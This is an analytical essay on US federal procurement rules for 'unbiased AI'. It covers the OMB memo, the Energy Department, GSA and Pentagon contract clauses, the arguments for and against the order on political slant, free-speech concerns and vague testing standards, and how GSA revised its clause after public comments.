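The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, mostly chose disclosure. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies on December 11, 2025 to request at least four things from a seller:

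- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers commonly publish most of this already, and none of the four items has to include a test of political slant. A developer could therefore supply all four for a model that recommended one party as often as GPT-6.1 Sol or Grok 4.7 did in the 2026 midterm test.

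Agencies can ask for more when the planned use calls for it, such as when the public will talk to the model. They may request system prompts, a description of the safety filters, details of any training done abroad, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, the approach Anthropic uses for Claude. Agencies may also ask about changes made to comply with other governments' rules. In *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, Kraus (2025) takes this to include the rules of US states.

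Vought also recognised that the principles matter more for some uses than for others. He noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although he encouraged agencies to follow them there. They expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

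The memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". According to Axios's *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), "woke" appears only in the order's title, and the guidance resembles how the government would treat high-risk contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) makes the same point in its headline.

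There are two gaps between the order and the memo. First, the order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language answers, and Vought asks agencies to apply his guidance to image generators only "where practicable", so the mandatory rules largely exclude the source of the best-known example of woke AI. Second, the order makes an exception for judgements that the end user can readily see, but a system prompt sent to a procurement office may never reach the person using an agency's chatbot.

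### Three agencies, three standards

The Department of Energy turned the principles into much firmer duties. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on May 8, includes a contract clause that bars a system's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Users can still explicitly ask for a perspective, but the clause has no exception for slant that the seller discloses. The order therefore requires a kind of neutrality from this department's suppliers.

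The seller has to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If the department finds a serious breach, it can set a deadline for the seller to fix the fault at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the seller's performance evaluation or end the contract. The clause doesn't cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites, including most of its national laboratories.

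Read literally, the clause conflicts with the department's demand for accuracy. A truthful answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. The department presumably doesn't want models to treat both positions equally, but its wording makes no exception for settled facts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, settled on a looser standard. Sellers must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA announced the clause on September 28, allowed contracting officers to use it immediately and made it mandatory from October 19. GSA may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Sellers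 must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The Pentagon gave its buyers more discretion. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo in which John Tenaglia, a senior procurement official, told buyers that they had to comply but could adapt the standard language to the risk of each purchase. His templates help them write the principles into the contract and choose which documents to demand.

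| Buyer | What the seller must provide | Testing for slant | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office's minimum for all agencies | Four kinds of documentation and support | Agencies may request the seller's results | Termination if the seller refuses to correct the fault |
| Energy Department | Similar documents, plus advance notice of important changes | The seller tests and re-checks every year | Free correction, withheld payment, suspension or termination |
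| GSA | Documents and testing methods on request, plus notice of changes that increase bias | The government may run its own tests | Suspension at any time, or termination with some of the costs |
| Pentagon | Documents chosen for each purchase | Varies by purchase | Varies by contract |

The same model could therefore meet one agency's terms and breach another's. This is partly because the order told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let sellers take different approaches.

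### The case for the order

The administration's main reason for the order is accuracy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that AI will shape how Americans learn and find information, and that built-in ideology distorts its answers and erodes public trust. By this reasoning, a government that buys a model known to falsify history would be paying for a defective product.

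There is also a democratic argument for holding public agencies to a stricter standard than private companies. Taxpayers from both parties pay for an agency's chatbot, and a person with a question about veterans' benefits can't switch to another Department of Veterans Affairs the way someone who dislikes ChatGPT's political slant can switch to Grok. Federal law already limits the political activity of civil servants at work, and a chatbot that answers the public for an agency does part of their job.

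Evidence that the order doesn't cite also supports the concern about slant. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, even Democrats thought that most companies' models leaned left. This supports requiring politically balanced answers, but it doesn't support singling out DEI, since the survey also covered subjects such as tariffs and school vouchers.

### An order against ideology that names one

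The most obvious objection is that the order applies its standard unequally. It lists several ideas associated with the left and none associated with the right. Developers who read it will learn that too much emphasis on systemic racism could lose them a contract, but will find no similar warning about Christian nationalism, for example. Axios reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

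Naming DEI can also discourage companies from running useful tests for demographic bias. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that officials might treat these tests as prohibited ideological content under GSA's first draft, even though state laws increasingly require them. Testing whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women, for example, protects accuracy as well as fairness.

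Supporters can reply that the order bans all ideological dogmas and gives DEI only as an example. The later documents strengthen this reply, because the memo doesn't mention DEI as a dogma and the Energy Department requires the demographic tests that worried Baker Botts. But the order is still in force, and agencies have to read their own rules in light of it.

Grok is a test of whether the government applies the principle to right-wing as well as left-wing bias. In August 2025, after the "MechaHitler" posts, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, partly because they said it failed the order's own standard. The next month GSA agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The budget office had not yet issued its rules, and GSA made similarly cheap deals with xAI's competitors, so the agreement doesn't prove favouritism.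 But the order's first months gave sellers little reason to think they would lose a contract over right-wing slant.

### Government pressure on speech

The free-speech objection is that the government is using its money to influence what chatbots tell everyone. American constitutional law gives the government considerable freedom when it buys or funds speech for its own purposes. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar doctors in a publicly funded family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion. By the same reasoning, an agency can presumably decide how its own chatbot should answer.

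The government has less freedom to control what its partners say elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, because the rule affected their speech outside the programme the government was funding. Which of these two cases the order more closely resembles depends on whether a developer can change the government's version of a model without changing the public's.

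If a system prompt is enough to comply, the government and public versions of a model can easily differ. GSA's first draft suggested it would be enough, because the government would have tested each system as configured for government users. If compliance requires different training, a company may find it cheaper to retrain one model for everybody than to maintain two. GSA's final clause covers how sellers "design, train, and configure" a model, so it could apply to choices that also affect the public version.

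It is also unclear whose speech a model's answers are. The Supreme Court has recognised that a social network can express itself by choosing which posts to show, but it hasn't decided whether the First Amendment also protects a model's answers, which no one at the company has read.

Companies may also give in without a lawsuit, because a large contract is worth more to them than a disputed sentence in a system prompt. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes a separate dispute in which a federal appeals court backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The ruling relied on a supply-chain security law, not on Trump's order, but it could make contractors more reluctant to publicise disagreements with the department.

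The best defense of the order is that it leaves the private market alone. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work, and a company can refuse its terms by giving up federal sales. This answers the charge of direct censorship better than the concern about pressure on companies, since few large developers would want to lose the government as a customer. Trump's successors would also have the same power, and could sign an order against a right-wing dogma instead.

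### Terms too vague to test

Other objections concern whether anyone can measure compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other civil-society groups urged GSA to remove the principles from its June draft, arguing that it hadn't explained how developers should implement or measure "historical accuracy", "scientific inquiry" or "objectivity". The government could then use its own tests to declare almost any model non-compliant, which would let an administration press developers to adopt its politics.

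Suppose an official asks a chatbot why police stop Black drivers more often than white ones, and the answer mentions systemic racism as an explanation some researchers support. One tester might consider this a fair account of the research, while another might call it unsolicited ideological content, because the official never asked about systemic racism and the order lists it as a DEI concept. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, similarly told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

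In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on one test of political slant and badly on another. A seller therefore can't know whether its model will pass unless it knows which kind of test the government will run.

Keeping the test questions secret has one advantage, since developers can train a model to do well on published questions without making it fairer in general. The government could reduce its discretion by publishing its scoring rules while still keeping the questions secret. It could also have raters from both parties judge the answers.

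Some sellers object that they don't control the models. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a coalition of contractors as writing that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data-analysis company whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic" system does. The budget office had partly anticipated this by telling agencies to expect less information from sellers further removed from the developer.

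### What GSA changed after the comments

GSA revised its clause twice, and some of the changes went against sellers. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and banned intentional partisan judgements, even those a user requests or can see, which the order allows. In June, GSA dropped the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA also listed ways ideology could enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. More than 75 comments followed over the summer.

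| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the principles | Ensure the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on ideology | Names DEI | Covers "ideological dogma" in general | Removed |
| Government's right to suspend the model | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
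| Seller's liability for decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs | Up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The last row covers the cost of removing a model after the government ends a contract because the seller breached it. On a $2 million order, the seller would now owe at most $500,000 of that cost, which makes the risk easier for a small company to price.

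Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had co-signed EPIC's comments, thought the shorter version left less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

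The revisions address the objection about impossible guarantees fairly well, because a seller can show reasonable efforts even if a model sometimes gives a slanted answer. They do less to fix the vagueness, because sellers must still document how they test for "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks, although GSA has deleted its list of those principles. The government can also still look for ideological content that the clause no longer bans, and suspend a model without waiting to see if the seller can correct it.
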